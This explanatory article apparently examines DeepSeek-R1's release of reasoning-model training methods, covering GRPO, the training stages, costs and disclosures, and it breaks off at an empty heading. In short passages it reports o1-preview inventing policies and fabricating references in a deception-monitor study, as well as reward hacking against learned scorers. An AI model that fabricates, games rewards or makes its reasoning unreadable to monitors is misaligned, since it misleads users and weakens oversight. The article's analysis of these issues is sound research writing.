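# DeepSeek's 2025 release of its reasoning-model training methods as a test of what secrecy costs

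## What was secret about reasoning models before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone could download, with a paper explaining how its researchers had trained it. R1 scored about as well in contest mathematics and programming as o1, which the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier without disclosing its training method. The release is a rough test of what such secrecy costs. Researchers outside a few companies had been guessing at the method, and now they could rebuild it, check it and look for its faults. Their work bears on what outside research became possible once a working method was public, and on how much the closed laboratories had been withholding. Closed laboratories are developers that sell access to their leading models but publish neither the models nor the know-how for training them.

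### Reasoning models

A language model begins as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next piece of text. Further training makes it useful as an assistant. A reasoning model gets an additional kind of training, which leads it to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, writes the poem at once. Its reasoning model, R1, first writes that the user wants a short poem and considers how the fish moves, then writes the poem. For harder questions, the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.

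Developers produce the habit mainly with reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries many answers to a question, and the training program adjusts it towards the answers that receive a higher reward. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can set the reward by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against tests. This is called a verifiable reward, and it saves the developer the expense of having people write worked solutions. The kinds of reasoning that tend to lead to right answers become more common, and the model also improves on questions, and in some subjects, that were not in the training.

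OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, reported a large gain over the company's previous model, GPT-4o, on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for the country's strongest high-school students. GPT-4o solved 1.8 questions on average, while o1 solved 11.1 with one attempt per question. o1's score rose to 12.5 when the majority answer from 64 attempts was used, and to 13.9 when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Accuracy also rose steadily with more RL during training and with longer reasoning before answering, which gave developers two further ways to turn computing power into better answers.

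### What a laboratory can publish or keep

A laboratory that has trained a reasoning model can decide separately whether to release its weights, recipe, training data and chains of thought. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and train it further, but the weights reveal only part of how the laboratory made it. The recipe covers the algorithm, the rewards, the data preparation, the settings and the order of the stages. A group that has the recipe can train its own reasoning model and change one ingredient at a time to find out what each does. With the training data, outsiders can repeat the work closely and check, for instance, whether exam questions had slipped into it.

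Developers of reasoning models can show or hide the chain of thought behind each answer. Readers can study it for signs of how the model reached its conclusion. They can also collect it in bulk and train another model on it, a practice called distillation, so showing it can help competitors.

A company can show a model's reasoning on a website without releasing the weights, or release the weights without disclosing the training method. This choice determines what research outsiders can do. They need to read the written reasoning to study whether it matches what drives the model's answers. Testing whether the training method causes undesirable behavior requires knowing the method and having enough computing power to run it.

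### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that a large-scale RL algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, that the process needed relatively little data, and that the limits on scaling it up differed substantially from those on ordinary pretraining. It also published the chains of thought that an early version, o1-preview, had written for several difficult problems. It left out the algorithm itself, the rewards, the training questions and the weights.

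The o1 system card, a safety report, added little about training data. Its 5 December 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024) listed only broad categories: public web data and open datasets, non-public material from partners (including paywalled content and specialised archives), and datasets built in-house. OpenAI remained reticent after January 2025. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assesses the later models o3 and o4-mini, gives the company one point across its first 28 items, on data, computing power and environmental impact. OpenAI earned that point for naming its web crawler and telling website owners how to block it.

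OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It defended this partly on safety grounds, arguing that if the chain of thought is legible and faithful, its staff can "read the mind" of the model and might one day catch it manipulating a user. This only works if the company does not train the chain of thought to look acceptable, and without such training the text may be unfit to show to the public. OpenAI also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons, and it conceded that the decision had disadvantages. Futurism reported, based on users' social media posts, that OpenAI emailed people who tried to extract the hidden text, warning that they could lose access to the model.

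The safety argument applies only to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's announcement gave no separate reason for withholding the algorithm, the rewards and the data, and the commercial motive is the obvious candidate. Hiding the chain of thought also meant that no outside group could repeat or challenge a deception study in the system card, because the hidden text was the evidence. In that study, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in the chains of thought and answers that o1-preview produced for about 100,000 artificial prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses. In most of these, the model had either invented a policy and left out information to comply with it, or made up a reference while its chain of thought indicated that the reference was invented. OpenAI had checked the monitor on a small internal dataset, where it was right 92% of the time.

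### From February 2024 to January 2025

Five dates mark out the period.

- **February 2024.** In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question and so saves the memory that a second, judging model would take up. They used it on a small mathematics model.
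- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI announced o1 and opened o1-preview to ChatGPT users and to selected developers.
- **20 November 2024.** DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website, reported scores level with o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems, and showed users the chain of thought as the model wrote it. The weights were still only a promise.
- **26 December 2024.** DeepSeek (2024) released V3, with weights and a paper. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and its base version became the starting point for R1.
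- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek (2025) released R1, with weights, a paper and a licence that allows commercial use.

A rival with comparable scores on two mathematics tests was online 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days after the announcement. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, had been public for seven months when o1 appeared, so at least one important component of a working recipe was not secret. Outsiders did not know which of the many published techniques mattered, in what combination and at what scale.

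*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents one group's first weeks of trying to reproduce o1, from the day of its announcement to 8 October. The group complained that o1's implementation, training data and even complete outputs were out of reach, and said that this lack of transparency was holding back technical progress. They tried four ways of constructing long chains of thought, and their main effort combined a model that grades each step with a branching tree of possible solutions. Their best result came from training on 327 worked examples that kept the false starts and corrections in. The resulting model beat one trained on conventional solutions by about eight percentage points on 500 competition problems. This was a real finding about training data, but the model was still far short of o1, which the group had said from the start it did not expect to equal.

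In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1. Working only from OpenAI's published material, they identified six behaviours in the sample chains of thought, such as breaking a task into parts, checking one's own work and proposing alternatives. Their plan had four parts: a model already able to imitate such behaviours, a well-designed reward, a search procedure that explores many partial solutions, and learning from the search results. They gave search a crucial role in both training and answering, following the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

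DeepSeek's researchers had tried similar methods and dropped them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) they reported that individual steps were hard to grade reliably and that the model could learn to exploit the grader. Tree search, which works in Go, struggled because text can continue in far more ways. They succeeded with RL that used rule-based rewards for the final answer. This suggests that the Fudan and Shanghai groups were spending part of their effort on dead ends that a published recipe would have helped them avoid. That inference is uncertain, because DeepSeek's researchers added that their failures did not prove those approaches unworkable, and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether o1 itself relied on search.

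Other outsiders were closer. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* presented a family of open models with their data, code and training recipe. The final training stage was Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards, the same principle that R1 would use at a larger scale. The models did well against others of their size, but the R1 paper's introduction states that no earlier published approach had reached general reasoning performance comparable to o1's.

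### Secrets as algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or some similar quality. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. The recipe for a reasoning model, which OpenAI was protecting, clearly fits this definition. The report takes no position on which insights companies should share.

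Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- *Complexity and size.* One person can memorise a short idea and carry it out of the building, while a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal.
- *Access.* The more employees need an insight for their work, the more ways it has to leak.
- *Medium and location.* An insight may sit in code, in documents, in slides for management or only in the heads of a few researchers.
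- *Observability.* Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from how the finished system behaves.

In discussing observability, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick that leaves no visible signature with insights that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, such as the concept of reasoning models. By this distinction, only part of the o1 secret was observable. From 12 September 2024 everyone knew that RL on chains of thought worked and kept working with more computing power, so rivals knew that the investment would pay off. The product did not reveal the choice of rewards, the order of the stages or the failed experiments, and hiding the raw chain of thought removed one of the few places where traces of them might have appeared.

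The RAND researchers add two properties that determine an insight's value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which depends on whether something better replaces it and how soon another party finds it independently. They note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks. The 130 days between o1 and R1 are not an exact measure of shelf life, because OpenAI had its method for some unknown time before announcing it, and because how independently DeepSeek arrived at its own is disputed. The researchers also stress that a method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Most university groups lose little when a method for training a 671-billion-parameter model is kept secret, unless it also works on smaller models.

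### What the release can test

Secrecy deprives outsiders of the work they would have done earlier with the method, minus whatever they could do without it. If a safety study needs a recipe that appears in January 2025 instead of September 2024, its result arrives about four months late. If the researchers could have run the study in November with the Tulu 3 recipe, secrecy delayed them by only about two months. If techniques from early 2024 would have been enough, secrecy didn't delay them at all. Because OpenAI never published o1's recipe, the episode can show only what outsiders lost by lacking any working recipe, not what they lost by lacking OpenAI's in particular.

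Computer security has the best-developed argument that secrecy does serious harm. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design. They grant that hiding a system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and wide scrutiny finds flaws sooner and teaches other designers to avoid them. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws they find. If secrecy about reasoning models did this kind of harm, then after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 outsiders should have quickly succeeded where they had failed the previous autumn. They should also have found faults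 in the training method, and remedies for them, that they could not have found without seeing the method.

The opposite expectation is that ideas spread despite secrecy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as hardware and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More and more actors can therefore reproduce what once took a large investor, while the large investor uses the same improvements to move further ahead. On this view, a laboratory's lead comes mostly from its spending, and hiding its methods delays others only briefly. If so, several groups should have reached similar methods at about the same time without help from DeepSeek's paper, and the recipe should break down into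 parts already in the open literature. The theory gives this view limited support, because Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has equal access to the improvements, which secrecy prevents. They also name proprietary algorithms among the things that widen a leader's advantage.

Secrecy might have hindered researchers and still been worthwhile, so its benefits have to be weighed as well. RAND's researchers point out that methods for improving a finished base model cost little compared with training one, so small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. If releasing such methods was dangerous, the publication of R1's recipe should have led to misuse, or to a damaging gain by a rival, that a delay would have prevented. A defender of secrecy would also want to show that the closed laboratories used the time well, for example on the kind of safety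 work that hidden chains of thought made possible for OpenAI.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of six smaller models distilled from it, a paper on the method, a licence that let anyone build on the models, and explicit permission to train other models on R1's outputs. It also sold access at $2.19 per million output tokens and left the chain of thought open to read. Enormous publicity followed, and publicity draws researchers to a topic whatever they can learn from it. Any of these could explain a jump in papers about reasoning models after that date, including papers that only prompt R1 and don't use the published method, so a jump alone wouldn't show the effect of publishing it.

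There is also no control group, because nobody can observe what would have happened if DeepSeek had released the weights but kept the method secret, or if OpenAI had published its recipe in September 2024. Research on reasoning was already growing that autumn, so some of the later work would have appeared anyway. The closest comparison is Tulu 3, a training recipe with verifiable rewards that came out with far less publicity than DeepSeek's. But its models did not rival o1, so a weaker response to it would prove little.

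The most useful check is to identify what each later study needed. An experiment that retrains a base model with DeepSeek's rewards needed the training recipe, or someone's reconstruction of it. A study of R1's internals needed the weights, but a study of its reasoning text could have used any model whose developer let outsiders see its chains of thought.

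## The method DeepSeek published for V3 and R1

DeepSeek published its method in two papers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the design, training and cost of the base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* covers the reinforcement learning that turned it into a reasoning model. DeepSeek later issued a much longer version of the R1 paper, and some of the settings and costs below are only in that version.

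### The base model

V3 is a transformer, the usual design for a language model. Each token passes through 61 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the token by itself. Nearly all the parameters are in the feed-forward parts, and DeepSeek reduced the computation by using only a small fraction of them for each token.

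From the fourth layer on, the feed-forward part consists of 257 small networks called experts. The same one processes every token, and its role is to capture general patterns and keep the output consistent, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining models of this design. A trained router scores the other 256 experts for each token and passes the token to the eight with the highest scores. Because of this design, called a mixture of experts, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on a given token.

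Conventional mixtures of experts send each token to one or two large experts, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek splits the experts into smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them. Suppose a layer has 32 experts and uses one per token. Splitting each expert into eight gives 256 small experts, with eight active per token. The amount of computation stays the same, but the number of possible combinations rises from 32 to about 410 trillion.

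Routers can come to send most tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the other experts poorly trained and their processors idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable routing bias, which the training program lowers after every step if the expert received too many tokens and raises if it received too few. In a trial on a model of 229 billion parameters, this scheme raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 40.2% to 46.3%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 68.3% to 67.2%.

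Four other techniques cut the cost or improved the result:

- *Compressed attention.* While a model writes, it stores a record of each earlier token so that it need not recompute it. With V3's settings, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 and expands them when it needs them. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, identifies this smaller store as the main advantage of the design. It matters all the more for reasoning models, because their answers are so long.
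- *Predicting two tokens.* During training, an extra module predicts the token after the next one, so each position in the text gives a second training signal. Developers can drop the module afterwards or use it to draft tokens ahead and speed up writing.
- *Shorter numbers.* DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version.
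- *Overlapping work and traffic.* Spreading experts over many machines meant that the processors would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. A scheduling algorithm called DualPipe lets them do both at once.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly English and Chinese, with a larger share of mathematics and code than its predecessor. The base model scored 61.6% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 49.0% for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which uses 11 times as many parameters per token. V3's strength in mathematics mattered for R1 because RL can only reinforce correct answers that a model already sometimes produces.

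V3's training ran on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours (one processor working for one hour) and less than two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 hours, and fine-tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek's researchers state that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. As a notional rental charge, it also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. A laboratory that copied V3's published design would still have to pay for a full training run, but it could skip many of the excluded experiments that led to the design.

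The V3 report, published 25 days before R1, also disclosed much of R1's method. It gave the GRPO formula, described the use of verifiable rewards, and stated that an internal R1 model had written the reasoning examples for fine-tuning V3's chat version.

### How GRPO works

An RL algorithm has to determine whether a model's answer to a question was better or worse than expected. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward at each token. Shao and colleagues dropped this second model to save memory and because its estimate is hard to learn when the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question as the expected reward.

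For a question *q*, the model writes *G* answers, *o₁* to *o_G*, and a rule or a learned scorer gives them rewards *r₁* to *r_G*. The advantage of answer *i* is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The training program then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to raise this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)\right], \quad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i|q)}$$

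Here π stands for a version of the model, and π(*oᵢ*|*q*) is the probability that this version writes answer *oᵢ* to question *q*.

- *The ratio ρᵢ* compares the model under training with the slightly older version that wrote the answer. It starts at 1. Making an answer more probable raises ρᵢ, which increases *J* if the advantage is positive and reduces it if the advantage is negative.
- *The clip and the minimum* cap the gain from one answer. Once the ratio has moved further than ε in the profitable direction, moving it further earns nothing, so a single batch cannot pull the model too far. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set ε to 10. This is a very loose cap, because a good answer's probability can grow elevenfold before it applies, and a bad answer's probability can fall without limit.
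- *The KL term* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how much that drift costs. With *x* as the reference copy's probability divided by the current model's, DeepSeek estimates the drift as *x* − log *x* − 1, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.
- *The averages* run over the answers in a group and over the questions in a batch.

Shao and colleagues wrote the same objective token by token and gave every token in an answer the advantage of the whole answer. A faulty step in a solution that ends correctly is therefore reinforced as much as the sound steps.

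For example, suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update pushes the right answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong answer down. If three answers were right and one wrong, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

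If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction so that the result is zero rather than undefined. The question then contributes only the KL term, however much computing went into the answers.

GRPO therefore learns only from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Larger groups help with hard questions. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of four attempts has about a 19% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 16 has about a 56% chance.

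GRPO's main benefit is that it uses fewer resources than PPO. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its common default value, but nearly as well once the researchers tuned that setting. GRPO also has an advantage for reasoning models. PPO applies its drift penalty at every token, which may discourage long answers, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward.

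In February 2024, Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. They sampled 64 answers per question, trained a model to score them, and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. For R1, DeepSeek kept the algorithm but changed most of the training setup around it. It scored answers to reasoning questions with rules instead of a trained model, and it started from a far stronger base model. In an R1 experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the cap was 32,768 tokens, which leaves room for a long chain of thought. An outsider who had read only the 2024 paper would have known the algorithm but not that these other changes were what mattered.

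### R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers first applied RL directly to V3's base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers, without advising it how to reason. The training program rewarded correct answers and, separately, following the format. The researchers avoided learned scorers because a model can find and exploit their flaws during long training, which is known as reward hacking.

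The questions needed answers that a program could check. DeepSeek's reasoning set contained about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 software bugs to fix. The researchers left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. If the questions were sampled evenly, each came up about four times.

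R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, the high-school contest on which OpenAI had demonstrated o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. The January version of the paper reported a final accuracy of 71.0%. The gains came mostly on harder questions. On MATH, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest of five levels, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length. According to DeepSeek, longer reasoning led to more correct answers, so RL made it more common. The researchers also tracked ten words that suggest reconsideration, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", which became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

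In one sample from the middle of training, the model stopped while solving an equation with nested square roots and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning alone can produce advanced problem-solving strategies, though other researchers have since questioned how much of the behaviour was new.

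One objection is that the base model might have learned long reasoning from o1's outputs on the web. To address this, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have contained o1's outputs. After about 10,000 RL updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-following version. The test shows that RL can improve reasoning without any exposure to o1, but it doesn't show how much of V3's own ability came from elsewhere.

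The method did not work on every model, so the choice of base model could decide whether an attempt to reproduce it succeeded. DeepSeek's early trials on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models' answers grew longer but repetitive. The researchers saw substantial gains only on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and they advised others to start with a large one. The Qwen2-Math result suggests that size is not the whole explanation, since that model is also small but was specialised for mathematics.

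R1-Zero was a poor product. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, while the base model it started from scored 58.6%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

To make a usable model, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages.

The first stage, the cold start, was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of long reasoning. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each question, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer in a readable form. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest using those as examples, and people checked the results. The annotators preferred reasoning in the first person, so R1 uses "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the pronoun. DeepSeek's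 researchers acknowledged that this was largely a product decision. They warned that the vivid style reflects their own engineering and could lead users to trust it more than they should.

DeepSeek then trained the model with RL on reasoning questions, using the same method as for R1-Zero plus a reward for the share of the chain of thought in the desired language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent, whereas language mixing got worse during training without it. Mathematics scores held steady with the reward, and programming scores fell slightly.

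DeepSeek then used the model from that stage to build a supervised training set of 804,745 examples. About 627,000 of them were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the researchers kept only correct answers whose chains of thought had no mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 178,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and partly came from V3's own fine-tuning data. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3's base model on the full set instead of continuing to train the model that had written the examples, so the final model learned the gains from RL by imitating text.

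The last stage was RL on all kinds of requests. Reasoning questions kept their rule-based rewards. Two learned scorers rated helpfulness and harmlessness on another 66,000 general questions and 12,000 on harmful requests. The helpfulness scorer was applied only to the final summary, to keep it from interfering with the reasoning. DeepSeek still observed reward hacking with this scorer. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

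The harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the chain of thought. OpenAI said it must not put this kind of pressure on o1's reasoning if staff are to rely on that reasoning for monitoring. The language reward and the rewritten cold-start examples also shaped how R1's reasoning reads. Researchers who study R1's chain of thought for signs of what drives its answers have to allow for all three influences.

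DeepSeek tested the model after each stage on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. The figures are the percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 98.1 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| After the cold start | 99.5 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After RL on reasoning | 100.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 100.0 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
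| R1, after RL on all requests | 100.0 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

The cold start and the reasoning RL account for most of the improvement on medium and hard problems. Scores on medium problems stayed about the same after training on the large supervised set, which is respectable for a model that had started again from the base and was also learning to write letters and stories. The table cannot show whether every stage was necessary, because that would require runs that each left out one stage.

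The extra stages also lowered some scores. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%. R1 scored 63.7% on a test of Chinese factual knowledge because safety training led it to decline some questions. DeepSeek's researchers say it would have scored over 70% without that training.

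### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1 and with the chat version of V3, which has the same base model as R1. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and Aider tests code editing in several programming languages. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which compare a model with human contestants.

| Test | R1 | o1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
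| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 63.4 | 36.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 | 1,134 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| Aider | 53.3 | 61.7 | 49.6 |
| SimpleQA | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

R1 led o1 on AIME 2024 by less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question paper, so the two models were level on that test. o1 was clearly ahead in factual knowledge, science and code editing. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's reports because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The testing conditions may therefore have differed.

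Leaked questions are a more serious worry. V3's training data ran until July 2024, after the 2024 exam, so it could have included discussions of the exam's problems. DeepSeek removed any passage that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its RL questions in mathematics from competitions before 2023. The researchers acknowledged that the filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 exam is a better check because it came after R1's training. On average, R1 answered 11.3 of the 15 questions correctly, o1 answered 12.0 and V3 answered 3.3. These results support the claim that R1 was comparable to o1 at contest mathematics, with o1 slightly ahead on new questions.

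R1 needed long responses to reach its accuracy. It solved 61.8% of a collection of 2024 competition problems and wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Letting GPT-4o try 16 times and taking the majority answer barely helped, even though this used more tokens in total than R1 did. Separate attempts can't build on one another, but within a long chain of thought the model can return to a mistake and correct it.

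### The distilled models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to make six smaller models. It fine-tuned existing Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama models from Meta for two or three passes over the examples, without any RL.

| Starting model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | 55.5 | 37.6 |
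| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 70.0 | 57.5 |

Even the smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME 2024, though not its 32.9% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek also tested whether RL could do as well without a teacher model by running it on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for over 10,000 steps. That model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version of the same size. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distilling from a stronger model improves a small model more than RL alone and takes less computing power, but that going beyond the best existing models still takes larger base models and more RL.

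For a group that wanted a capable small model, R1's written reasoning was more useful than its RL training method. OpenAI withheld this kind of text by hiding o1's chain of thought.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek published the cost of the R1 work only in the later version of the paper. The prices again assume $2 per GPU hour.

| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
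| Writing the supervised examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 processors, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. At that rate, each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers cost a little under four cents, including the training done on it. DeepSeek also benefited from its efficiency work on V3. It reused DualPipe for the training updates and used the module that predicts an extra token to speed up answer generation, a large part of the work in this kind of RL.

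The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3 and of preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 processors. The table also has no entry for the failed attempts with step-by-step grading and tree search. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, of which the R1 work makes up about 5%. A laboratory that already had a base model as good as V3 could therefore have trained it to o1's level in mathematics for a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, if it had known which method to use.

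## What DeepSeek left out and what it disclosed later

DeepSeek has described R1's training three times. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* was about 20 pages long and came out with the model's weights on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025 with a supplement of more than 70 pages. In January 2026 DeepSeek replaced its original paper with a long version that combines the *Nature* article and the supplement. The long version added almost nothing to the training recipe, so nearly all the new information came out in September, 240 days after the release.

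| Item | January 2025 paper | Added by September 2025 | In none of the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO formula | Comparison with PPO | – |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | Symbols without values | Most values, including the clip ratio | Clip ratio for R1-Zero, length of R1's first RL stage |
| Reward rules | Accuracy, format and language rewards in outline | Formulas, weights, training of the learned scorers | Code that checks answers |
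| RL prompts | Subjects only | Counts by category, some samples | The full set |
| Supervised data | Rough totals | Counts by subject, prompts, worked examples | The full set |
| Training code | None | Parts that serve V3's design | The RL program |
| Infrastructure | None for RL | Description of the RL system | – |
| Cost | None for R1 | $294,000 | Cost of failed experiments |
| Failed attempts | Step-by-step grading, tree search | RL on small models | – |
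| Safety tests | None | Full report | – |
| Weights | R1-Zero, R1, six distilled models | – | Three intermediate models, learned scorers |

Readers in January 2025 had the formula, the kind of reward and the order of the stages, but DeepSeek did not report until September that its early RL trials on small models had failed. Its researchers listed this among the findings that might help others reproduce the work. The warning would have been most useful in January, when groups with modest budgets were choosing a model to start from.

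### The clip ratio

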